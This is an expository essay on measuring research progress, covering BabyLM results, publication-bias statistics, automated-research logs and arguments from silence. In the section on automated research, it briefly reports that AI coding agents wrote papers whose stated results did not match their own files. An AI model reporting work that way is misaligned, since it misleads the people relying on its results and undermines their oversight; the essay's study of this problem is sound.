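The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

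In 2023, ELC-BERT won both tracks with a transformer in which each layer draws on a weighted mix of all the layers before it. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 85% on BLiMP, compared with 75% for the organisers' best baseline and 84% for Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on about 2 trillion words and pieces of words. The best entry was about 3% below human performance, and Warstadt and colleagues thought models would probably reach the human level within a few years. Part of the ten-point gain over the baseline may come from tuning, since the organisers had chosen the baseline's settings loosely and expected that others could improve them.

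ELC-BERT was also trained on the 100 million words more than 450 times over, or about 45 billion words in total, and on the 10 million words more than 2,000 times over. Warstadt and colleagues noted that it had processed about as many examples as BERT, an earlier Google model whose training set was some 30 times as large. They considered this interesting but neither plausible as a model of how a child learns nor affordable for most universities.

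GPT-BERT, a model trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden within a text, won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong relationship between teams' scores and the amount of computation they used in training.

In 2025 the organisers responded by limiting repetition. Models in the larger track could now train on at most a billion words, counting repeats, which usually meant ten passes through the text. The organisers also retrained GPT-BERT, the old winner, under this limit as a baseline and gave it the same tests as the new entries. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to human readers and learners.

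| Model, 100-million-word track, 2025 | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Diffusion, winner for language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT, winner for human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best of six results on each measure | 63.0 | 26.5 |
| A plain GPT-2 design | 55.4 | 17.1 |

GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, beat every new entry on both measures. Taking the best of its six results gives it an advantage, but five of the six were above 58.4 on the language tasks. In the 10-million-word track, though, the new winner for language tasks scored 58.3, just ahead of GPT-BERT's best result of 57.3. The gain in human-likeness was larger, from 19.8 for the best baseline to 31.5 for the winner.

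*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept the limit on repetition, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and kept GPT-BERT as the main baseline two years after its win. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, after about 100 million words of training. This was an interim score, months before the workshop planned for October. It is lower than ELC-BERT's 85% in 2023, but ELC-BERT was allowed roughly 45 times as much training, so the difference doesn't show that the field went backwards.

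### What the organisers say about computation

The challenge limits words but not computation, so a team can still use a larger model, or train hundreds of models and enter the best. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded groups keep this advantage, but argue that the resulting training recipes will at least be affordable for others to repeat. They don't limit computation directly because measuring it is technically harder than counting words and might put people off entering. Another reason is that, by some estimates, the entries probably don't use more computation than a child's brain has available.

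In 2025 the organisers no longer found a strong relationship between computation and scores in the two text-only tracks. Charpentier and colleagues took this as a sign that some methods are better for reasons other than the computation they use. The limit on passes may have weakened the relationship, though, because it stopped teams from using hundreds of extra passes to raise their scores. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that computation was unimportant in earlier rounds.

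### Applying the signs to BabyLM

The 2025 result is a clear case of an old baseline remaining competitive, since no entry in the larger track beat the 2024 winner under equal limits. That meets the definition of non-progress, but only for a narrow problem and a single year. Few teams were trying, too. The track had seven models from four teams, compared with 24 models from 11 teams in 2023.

The later use of methods is a more favourable sign. ELC-BERT built on LTG-BERT, a transformer design that combined several known improvements for small datasets. GPT-BERT also built on LTG-BERT, and both of the 2025 winners for language tasks used GPT-BERT's design. Competing teams did not have to copy one another, so this is good evidence that the design works.

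Sorting the text from easy to hard, known as curriculum learning, has done worse. It was the most popular approach in 2023, when 13 of 31 teams tried a version of it, mostly without consistent gains. It was the most popular again in 2025, and the best results again came from changes to the model or to what it was trained to predict. Readers can see this only because the challenge publishes failed attempts. However, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, although orderings chosen by people haven't consistently helped, orderings based on the model's own predictions during training have made a substantial difference.

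Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but the organisers have repeatedly struggled to get small models to do this. When they tested it in 2023, their baselines often did no better than chance, so they trained the models further on each task instead. They tried again in 2025, and the ability still didn't develop reliably. Their 2026 call for papers describes it as an open question. The rules may be partly responsible. Charpentier and colleagues cite research suggesting that the necessary mechanism appears only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion words and pieces of words, and the rules now let a model see at most a billion words. Scores on one test of general knowledge also stayed close to chance in both 2024 and 2025.

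Learning from pictures looks like another failure, though children see many of the things they hear about. In 2024 no entry that combined text and images beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 the only such entry also failed to beat them, and for 2026 the organisers dropped the separate track. But models in a 2025 workshop paper by Ganescu and colleagues did beat the baselines. They argued that the ready-made image data supplied by the organisers may have limited what entrants could achieve. As with the memory networks, the problem could be the test, and someone who read only the competition results would miss the one success.

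The goal has also changed. The organisers' text is meant to resemble what children hear and read, but teams may substitute their own. The version of GPT-BERT that won in 2024 took a third of its training text from the organisers' collection, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, which is text written by a larger language model. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10% of the total was speech addressed to children. The 2025 winner of the smaller track used none. These choices make sense for engineers who want to get the most out of 100 million words, but a high score on such data is weaker evidence of whether a model could learn from what a child hears.

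Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally still score below people on tests of grammar. They also doubt that the usual test treats models and people alike, since a person can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it. Wilcox (2025) and other organisers had written, in a paper for cognitive scientists, that the first round showed that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way people plausibly do.

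The answer therefore depends on which problem the reader wrote down at the start. Learning English grammar from 100 million words, with unlimited repetition, was close to solved in 2023. When models were limited to about ten passes over the text, the leading method of 2024 was still ahead a year later. The competition has produced little evidence of progress toward learning as much as a 12-year-old knows.

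### Two readings of the same result

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about how soon it might arrive and drew opposite conclusions from BabyLM. They agreed that current language models need much more data than people do. Benson-Tilsen saw this as one reason to think the models lack important ideas. Demski once held a similar view, that transformers can't represent human concepts well and so have to memorise many cases where a person would learn one rule.

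BabyLM changed Demski's mind. According to Demski, a few design changes and more passes through the data were enough to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about as much text as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed: "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?"

Demski replied that, on the old view, even GPT-2's level should have been impossible with so little data. The teams' modest results were unsurprising given their small budgets, and a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level or beyond. On this account, companies use huge amounts of text because it has been the easiest way to improve their models, and they could close much of the gap with people if they tried.

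Demski compared the result with what a theory had ruled out, so even one limited success was enough. Benson-Tilsen compared it with what a person can do, and GPT-2 is far behind that.

The scores support Demski on grammar, where ELC-BERT matched a model trained on thousands of times as much text. But the small models had little general knowledge and the baselines could not reliably learn tasks from a prompt, so the scores don't support a claim about general competence. ELC-BERT's 450 passes over its training text matter less for Demski's argument than for a theory of how children learn, because a company running out of text can train its model on the same text many times if it can pay for the computing.

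The failure to beat GPT-BERT in 2025 fits Benson-Tilsen's view but is weak evidence for it. Results from four university-scale teams working under a strict limit on repetition can't show what a large company could do without that limit. The tests also don't measure the ability that concerns Benson-Tilsen most, forming new concepts for oneself, as a child forms the concept of a chair before learning the word. A model could score 100% on BLiMP without this ability.

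Testing Demski's prediction about GPT-4 would require training a much larger model on the same 100 million words, with far more computation, and evaluating it on a wide range of abilities. BabyLM contains no such comparison, and the 2023 results give little indication of how it would turn out, since some teams did better with larger models while others did well with very small ones. The absence of this follow-up has an innocent explanation, because the organisers designed the challenge for university budgets and every participant in 2023 came from a university or an independent research institute. Companies had plenty of text and little reason to restrict themselves to 100 million words. Demski expects them to try similar methods once they run short of data, although they might not publish what they find.

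## Can the unpublished failures be counted?

BabyLM publishes the scores of its unsuccessful entries, but most machine learning research has no such record. Someone who wants to know how many attempts failed can look for signs of unpublished studies in published results, ask researchers what they gave up on, or read the logs of AI systems that run experiments automatically. Nobody has yet counted the failures across the whole field.

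### Statistical tests for missing studies

Researchers who combine many studies of one question have several ways to check for missing ones. One is the funnel plot, which shows each study as a point, with the measured effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, smallest at the top. Small studies are less precise, so chance scatters their results more widely on both sides of the true effect, and the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one of the lower corners is empty.

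Judging the shape by eye is informal, as *Mindfulness and foreign language achievement*, a meta-analysis that discusses the method, points out. Researchers therefore add a calculation such as Egger's test, which fits the line

effect / SE = a + b × (1 / SE),

where SE is the standard error. If every study measures the same effect b and differs only by random error, a should be close to zero. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, it won't be.

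The p-curve uses only significant results. If there is no real effect, p-values below 0.05 are evenly spread, so 20% of them fall below 0.01 and another 20% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and each study has a 50% chance of detecting it, about 54% fall below 0.01 and only about 7% between 0.04 and 0.05. A flat curve therefore suggests that the published successes are chance results from many studies of effects that don't exist, but it doesn't show how many such studies were run.

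The test for excess significance compares the number of studies that succeeded with the number expected to succeed. If twenty studies each have a 50% chance of detecting an effect, about ten should succeed. The chance of 18 or more successes is about 1 in 5,000, so a literature with 18 is probably missing some failures or has inflated some results. The calculation needs an estimate of the true effect, which usually comes from the same published studies. If that estimate is too high, the expected number of successes will be too high as well, and the test may miss the bias.

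Most machine learning papers lack what these tests need. Many give no standard error or p-value. The papers also don't measure a common effect, as trials of a single drug do. Twenty papers on image recognition propose twenty methods and compare them with various baselines. Papers that share a benchmark usually share its test set, so they all have the same number of test problems and there are no small studies to compare with large ones. The tests also assume independent errors, but errors on a shared test set are related, because a set of pictures that happens to suit one method may suit similar methods.

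A crude version of the excess significance test is still possible. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, an earlier survey by Boulesteix and colleagues, found that none of 43 papers on new methods reached a negative conclusion. If all 43 methods really were better and each study had an 80% chance of showing it, about 34 studies should have succeeded, and the chance that all 43 would is less than 1 in 10,000. Either some failures are missing from the literature, or some authors adjusted their method or their tests until the method came out ahead.

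The number of missing failures depends on the share of new methods that really are better, which is unknown. If all of them are, and better methods succeed 80% of the time, 43 successes imply about 54 attempts, of which 11 failed. If only one in ten is better, and useless methods appear to succeed 5% of the time, the success rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%, so 43 successes imply 344 attempts and 301 failures.

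### Sample size and accuracy in clinical studies

Studies that use machine learning for diagnosis come closer to meeting the requirements. Many groups attempt the same task, such as using brain scans to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. Each group recruits its own participants, so the studies vary in size. A reader can also estimate the standard error of each accuracy, which is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n people.

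Larger machine learning studies have often reported lower accuracy than smaller ones, even though programs generally learn better from more data. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas et al., 2019) reviewed studies that tried to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people and found that those with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy.

Flint and colleagues investigated the pattern in depression studies in a 2021 paper, *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. Using scans from 1,868 people, they trained a program that was right 61% of the time. They then drew small random samples from the same data and treated each as a separate study. Accuracy reached 95% in some samples of 20 people and 75% in some samples of 100.

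Selective publication would turn this scatter into a trend, with larger studies reporting lower accuracy. If researchers published only scores of at least 75%, then for a program that is right 61% of the time, they would publish about 15% of tests on 20 people but only about 0.2% of tests on 100 people.

Leakage can produce the same slope even if every study is published. It occurs when information about the test patients reaches the program before the test. For example, researchers may use everyone's data to pick the brain measurements that best separate patients from healthy people, and only then set some people aside for testing. With thousands of measurements and few people, some measurements will separate the groups by chance, and they will also separate the people in the test, whose data helped select them. In simulations, Vabalas and colleagues found that selecting measurements this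 way inflated accuracy considerably more than tuning did. A common form of cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set, was strongly biased in small samples, and some bias remained with 1,000 people.

Recruitment may also matter, because a small study at one hospital may include only clear-cut cases, all scanned on the same machine, which makes the task easier. The slope is therefore good evidence that high accuracy in small studies is unreliable, but it can't be used to calculate how many studies are missing.

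### Asking researchers what they abandoned

Boulesteix and two colleagues tried to count unpublished failures directly in 2015. They chose the narrow question of whether a trained random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, can reveal which pairs of variables interact. A gene and a drug interact, for example, if the drug helps people with one version of the gene more than others. Conversations with other experts had suggested that many people had tried to answer this question and not published.

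The team searched for published attempts and emailed 67 researchers who might have made unpublished ones. Most had written papers on random forests. The questionnaire asked what they had tried, how well it worked, whether and when they gave up, and whether they had told anyone. Twenty-eight replied, and 24 of them answered at least one question.

The survey didn't produce an estimate of how many attempts had failed. The team instead reported the difficulties, several of which would affect any such survey. Nobody has a list of everyone who might have tried. Neither success nor publication is a yes-or-no matter, because a method may work for some kinds of data and not others, and a failed idea may appear as a paragraph in a paper about something else. Some attempts were variants of one another, and some may have stopped after a few bad results, before there was a study to count.

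The team also argued that a gap between the publication rates of successes and failures isn't enough to show bias, because some failures come from senseless ideas or badly designed studies. Under their definition, there is no publication bias if

Pr(published | success, sense, soundness) = Pr(published | sense, soundness).

Once readers know that the idea made sense and the study was sound, the result shouldn't affect the study's chance of publication. To apply this standard to unpublished work, someone would have to judge the quality of studies described only in a few lines of an email.

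An earlier survey did estimate how much work goes unpublished, but it had a lower response rate. *Publication and related biases in health services research*, a systematic review, describes a 2007 survey by Ammenwerth of people who evaluate computer systems in health care. Respondents had published about half of the evaluations they reported. Their reasons for not publishing the rest included lack of time, limited scientific quality, and a belief that the results wouldn't interest others. Of the 722 people contacted, 136 replied (19%), and those with many unpublished studies may have been more or less willing to answer than others.

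Preregistration, which a NeurIPS workshop tried to introduce, would allow failures to be counted without relying on researchers' memories. Each plan records an attempt, so anyone could later check how many succeeded. But researchers who volunteer to preregister may differ from those who don't, and the count would have to include plans nobody finished.

### Logs of automated research

AI agents can now propose a change to a machine learning program, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to choose the next change. Their logs include failed attempts as well as successful ones, which makes these logs the most complete record of failed experiments in the field.

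The logs are more reliable than the papers that agents write. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents produce 117 papers and compared each with its underlying files. Reported results didn't match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot's Kimi Code.

One of the largest logs comes from DeepScientist, a system that tried to beat the best published methods on three tasks: speeding up language models, detecting text written by AI, and finding which agent in a team caused a failure. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that the system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 led to progress. The system wrote five papers, and someone who read only those would see five successes and none of the roughly 1,080 failures.

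In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents modify three public training programs. Of 1,197 trials, 45 counted as improvements and 592 ran properly without improving anything. The other 560 crashed, ran over their limits or failed in some other way.

| Study | What was counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | About 1,100 tested ideas | 21 led to progress (1.9%) |
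| Ning and colleagues | 1,197 trials | 45 improvements (3.8%) |
| Ning and colleagues | 637 trials that ran properly | 45 improvements (7.1%) |
| Chi and colleagues | 290 final submissions | 166 at least matched the original program (57%) |

The last row is from *AI4AI-Bench*, in which Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent four hours to improve the training method in a research project. They then ran the agent's final code from scratch and scored it with a test the agent couldn't access. The rate is much higher partly because the agents could try several changes and submit the best, and partly because matching the original counted as success. Published papers are more like these final submissions than like single trials, since researchers also keep working until they have something to show. The success rate can therefore be high among papers even if it is very low among attempts.

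Smaller projects also report many failures. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes hundreds of automated experiments that produced 19 claimed discoveries, six of which reviewers judged at least minimally sound and new. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas for each existing paper to find one that improved on it. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), three of four ideas failed early in the experiments.

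An average can show that new ideas do more harm than good overall, but not how many of them fail. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose changes to a program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. The original program reached 48.0% accuracy. Changes to the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on which language model proposed them, and the best reached 67.4%. A few very bad ideas could have pulled the averages down, so most of the others may still have helped.

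### Why these rates don't transfer to people

A trial may fail because of bad programming rather than a bad idea. Experts who examined 300 of DeepScientist's failures found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. If that share holds for all its failures, only about 430 were fair tests of the idea, and the success rate rises from 1.9% of all trials to about 4.6% of fair tests. A person would often have found the error and tried again.

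The rate also depends on the standard of success and on how long the search has been running. In the largest of Ning's experiments, 16 of the first 200 trials were improvements (8%), compared with 20 of the next 700 (2.9%). Easy gains may have run out, or later changes may have had to beat a better program. Separate runs that couldn't use the record of earlier trials produced only three improvements in 200. Because the rate varies this much within one task, it can't be used as an estimate for research in general.

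The attempts in a log aren't independent either. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that an agent's proposals tend to stay within one family of similar ideas, and that separate runs on the same task can level off at very different scores. Agents in the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) failed to back out of approaches that weren't working. A hundred logged failures may therefore all be versions of one bad idea, and are probably less varied than a hundred failed human projects would be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites evidence that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

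People also discard many ideas before writing any code, and no log records these. This matters because when Weng's team skipped DeepScientist's filter and tested 100 random ideas for each task, almost none succeeded. Weng and colleagues say their system's success rate mirrors the reality of frontier research, but they give no comparable count of human attempts.

### Whether AI systems inherit the bias

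Two papers from 2026 argue that publication bias now affects AI systems as well as human readers, because language models learn about science from the published record. Neither tests the claim directly.

In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that models trained mostly on successful experiments will misjudge which research is likely to work. Lee also thinks that failures are worth publishing now that a language model can search far more records than a person can read. Toniato and colleagues, whom Lee cites, improved a model's predictions of chemical reactions by adding failed reactions to its training data. Their result shows that records of failure can be useful in one field, but not that models expect too much success without them.

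Lee proposes to test that with 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. Language models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what researchers knew when it started. In a second experiment, the models would also receive records of related trials: only successes, only failures, both, or both with explanations of the failures. Lee expects the successes alone to make predictions worse, but has run neither experiment and describes the paper as a conceptual framework.

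In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) makes three estimates of a "null result gap", defined as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% as successful and subtracts the 36% that succeeded when other researchers repeated 100 studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. Replication is an imperfect measure of truth, since a repeat study can miss a real effect, and Chauhan presents the gaps only as rough estimates. None of them is for machine learning.

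Chauhan then argues that an automated research system widens the gap when it retrieves papers, summarises them and evaluates the resulting ideas. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18. Chauhan chose the multipliers after reading studies of related biases and did not measure them in a working system. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation can't show that a system reduces the bias. Multiplying psychology's gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares, and Chauhan says to read it as an index. Chauhan leaves to future work the measurements that would support the argument, such as tests on collections with a known share of negative results.

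*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) bears on Lee's first hypothesis, although it is not a study of publication bias. The researchers collected 288 proposed changes to programs for eight past prediction contests, ran them, and used five language models to predict each new score. The best model correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and the worst for 69%. When a change did not affect the score, the models predicted almost no difference on average, whereas a bias towards predicting success should have led them to predict gains. They also underestimated both large gains and large losses.

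That is some evidence that the models are not generally too optimistic about machine learning experiments, but the test made harmful changes easier to recognise. Bansal's team had asked for half of the changes to be designed to worsen the score, and the models saw both the idea and the code, so they may have identified many of the harmful ones. Researchers rarely propose a change that they expect to fail, so the models may still be too optimistic about the ideas researchers normally test.

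## When does silence in the literature show that nothing was found?

Nobody can count the failed attempts on most machine learning problems, so a reader often knows only that no paper reports a solution. Concluding from this that nobody has found one is an argument from silence, an inference that something didn't happen because no record mentions it. Historians distrust such arguments, but philosophers have worked out when they are strong.

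### Silence in history, fossils and archaeology

Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in detail, but didn't mention that it destroyed Pompeii. A historian who had only Pliny's letters might conclude that the town survived. Before inferring from a writer's silence that something didn't happen, historians usually ask whether the writer would have known about it and had a reason to record it.

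In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew turned these questions into a calculation. For modern historians to have a record of an event that happened, someone had to notice it, then record it, and the record had to survive and reach them. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives the approximate chance that historians would have a record if the event happened. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) gives two examples for an event that had an even chance of happening. Silence raises the probability that it didn't happen from 0.5 to 0.79 if each step has a probability of 0.9, but only to 0.59 if each step has a probability of 0.67.

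Milstead applies the method to a Victorian argument about the Bible. Walter Cassels claimed that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. This argument depends on six steps, since Papias and Eusebius each had to notice the gospels' standing and write about it, and both records had to survive. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the silence raises the probability of Cassels's claim from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

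The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed a similar problem in biology in 2009. He showed that if nobody has found a fossil intermediate between two species, this is some evidence that they have separate ancestors. The evidence is very weak because most animals leave no fossil and people have found only some of the fossils that exist. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, gives the general argument in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. If seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more probable, not seeing it must make the hypothesis less probable, because the original probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. The size of the change depends on how likely the sign was to appear.

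*Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) combines Sober's and McGrew's models to explain why archaeologists rely on silence more than other researchers who study the past. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding a trace that exists, and there is a 10% chance that a stray trace lies at a site where nobody lived. Finding nothing is then only 1.1 times as likely at an uninhabited site as at an inhabited one. If a careful excavation raises the chance of detection to 80%, finding nothing is 4.6 times as likely at the uninhabited site. Archaeologists can expect to find something at an inhabited site because settlers leave large amounts of broken pottery and stone.

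Silence in the literature is much stronger evidence that a machine learning problem is unsolved when the problem is famous than when it is obscure. Other groups usually cite the solution to a famous problem, copy it and build it into their baselines, as they did with the transformer. A solution to an obscure problem may appear in only one paper that few people read.

### How much silence should change a reader's mind

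Let r be the reporting probability, the chance that the open literature by now contains a claim of success if someone has solved the problem. Let f be the chance that it contains such a claim if nobody has. Bayes' theorem states that an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The probability of silence is 1 − r if someone has solved the problem and 1 − f if nobody has. Therefore

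odds of "solved" after silence = earlier odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

odds of "solved" after a claim = earlier odds × r / f.

Suppose researchers have solved 300 of 1,000 problems, so the probability that any one is solved is 0.3 before we check the literature. If r is 0.9 and nobody ever claims a false success, the literature contains claims about 270 of the solved problems and nothing about the other 30 or the 700 unsolved ones. Only 30 of the 730 problems without a claim are solved, or about 4%. If r is 0.3 instead, 210 of the 910 problems without a claim are solved, or about 23%. This is not far below the initial 30%, so silence is then weak evidence that a problem is unsolved.

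Now suppose that r is 0.9 again but f is 0.6, so researchers also claim to have solved 420 of the 700 unsolved problems. Of the 690 problems with a claim, 270 are really solved, which is 39%. Of the 310 without a claim, 30 are solved, or about 10%. The table adds two more cases, all starting from 0.3:

| r | f | Probability of "solved" after silence | After a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
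| 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Silence is informative when researchers are eager to publish successes, because anyone who had solved the problem would probably have announced it. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a paper on when people read meaning into missing statements, suggests that sources often stay silent when they want their audience to believe something but outside constraints prevent them from saying it. Machine learning researchers want to report a solution, and the main constraint is probably that they need results to support it.

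If that constraint is weak, researchers also publish false successes. Claims then become weak evidence, because they appear almost as often for unsolved problems as for solved ones. Silence also becomes somewhat weaker evidence, because fewer unsolved problems are without a claim. In the example with f at 0.6, silence is still stronger evidence than a claim, since it divides the odds by 4 while a claim multiplies them by only 1.5. Wallach points out that the same can happen in archaeology, where researchers often disregard a single find that seems out of place. For example, archaeologists who dated the arrival of domestic camels in the southern Levant to the late tenth century BC kept that date despite one bone fragment in an older layer.

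Readers can lower f by being stricter about what they count as a claim. The fourth row of the table shows the possible effect of counting only successes that a second group has confirmed. This also lowers r, since nobody has rechecked some of the real successes, but a claim becomes far more convincing and silence remains useful. The last row shows an unusual case in which false claims are more likely than true ones, perhaps because those who solve the problem keep their solutions secret, so silence makes a solution more probable.

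The re-measurement studies estimate the share of published claims that are false. That share depends on how many problems researchers have solved as well as on f, so the studies don't give f directly. With r at 0.9 and f at 0.6, 61% of the claims are false if researchers have solved 300 of the 1,000 problems, and 86% if they have solved 100.

We can do a similar calculation with real counts from Franco's archive of social science experiments. Of the 221 experiments, 91 (41%) had strong results, and researchers published 56 of those 91, so the equivalent of r is 0.62. Of the 165 experiments without a published strong result, 35 (21%) had a strong result that went unpublished. Learning that an experiment has no published strong result therefore roughly halves the probability that it had one, from 41% to 21%, even though more than a third of strong results stayed unpublished.

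### What a high reporting probability requires

A reader sees a solution only if someone recognises it as a solution and publishes it, enough time passes, and the reader finds it. If each of these four conditions has a probability of 0.85 given the ones before it, the probability r that the reader sees the solution is only 0.52. Silence then lowers the probability that a solution was found from 0.3 to 0.17.

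Some of the best evidence on how these steps fail comes from mathematics, where a proof can settle whether someone has solved a problem. Thomas Bloom's website lists many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open". In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to problems marked open, and found complete published solutions to ten.

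A success can go unrecognized, sometimes because the people who solved a problem didn't know that anyone had asked about it. A 1984 paper contained a general theorem that answered one of Erdős's questions about functions of complex numbers, but it mentioned neither Erdős nor the question and used different vocabulary. In machine learning, a poor test can also hide a success, as may have happened with memory networks, and small experiments can miss an advantage that appears only at large scale.

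Publication bias makes silence stronger evidence that nothing was found, because researchers have a strong incentive to publish a success. But a success may still go unpublished if researchers lack the time to write it up or a company keeps it secret.

**Time.** The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's condition for trusting silence, as Wallach paraphrases it, is that if the claim were true, one would have good evidence for it *by now*. Suppose that half of all successes become public within a year, half of the rest in the following year, and so on. Six months after a success, the chance that it is public is 29%, so silence lowers the probability that someone had succeeded by then from 0.3 to 0.23. After three years the chance is 88%, and silence lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.05. Finding nothing in a search in December 2026 is therefore much stronger evidence against a solution found by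 2023 than against one found in the past six months.

Readers often overestimate how thoroughly they have searched. One of Erdős's questions from 1958 had an answer by 1961, but it was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Even the review of the 1961 paper in the standard database of mathematics did not mention it. Another question came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, which would have taken a person a very long time to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a third was a problem China had set in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

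These weren't rare among the problems that AI systems closed. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, went through 700 of the problems marked "open". According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it solved four that apparently nobody had solved before and helped find existing solutions to nine others.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explained that the solutions were already on the internet. Weil had taken the label "open" on the Erdős problems site as proof that no solution existed. According to remarks by Bloom that the technology news site The Decoder reported, the label means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

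A failed search is stronger evidence if the searcher records how they searched. Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting notes on the site when language models could find no published solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. But ten such notes are weaker evidence than ten independent searches, because similar models are likely to miss the same papers.

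The conclusion also shouldn't extend beyond the places searched. Wallach's example is the theory that people first reached the Americas about 13,500 years ago. For many years it rested partly on the absence of older traces at many sites, but later discoveries at other sites strongly challenged it. Similarly, someone who searches the proceedings of three machine learning conferences learns little about solutions published in robotics journals or in Chinese.

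### Estimating the reporting probability

In his 1966 analysis of arguments from silence, John Lange doubted that anyone could determine these probabilities objectively, because a historical event may be the only one of its kind. The philosopher Michael Strevens raised a related objection to Sober's analysis. If the strength of the evidence depends on background assumptions that scientists judge differently, silence may give one scientist a good reason to change their mind without being objective evidence that others must accept.

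Milstead replies to Lange that a reader can still try the highest and lowest reasonable values of r. If r is between 0.5 and 0.9 and nobody makes false claims, silence lowers a 0.3 probability that the problem is solved to between 0.18 and 0.04. The problem is probably unsolved at either end of that range, so the reader doesn't need to know r exactly. If r could be as low as 0.1, the upper end is 0.28 and the argument may have almost no force.

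Estimating r is easier in machine learning than in ancient history, because similar successes happen repeatedly. A reader can look up past solutions to comparable problems and check how long after the work each one became public. This will overestimate r, because the list can't include successes that are still unknown.

### Tried and failed, or hardly tried

Silence in the literature can be strong evidence that nobody has solved a problem, even if nobody has worked on it, since problems that nobody works on rarely get solved. But it is evidence that the problem is hard only if people have tried to solve it.

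Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that existing methods could solve a problem. If someone has definitely made a serious attempt, and a success would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, silence lowers the reader's estimate to 4%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone made such an attempt, the chance of seeing a success if existing methods could solve the problem falls to 10% × 90% = 9%, and silence lowers the estimate only to 28%.

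More failed attempts give stronger evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be moderate, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, or hard, with a 1% chance. After one failure, the probability that it is moderate falls from 50% to 45%. After twenty independent failures, it falls to about 1%, because 0.8²⁰ is 0.012 and 0.99²⁰ is 0.82. If all twenty attempts were versions of the same idea, the result is closer to having seen one failure.

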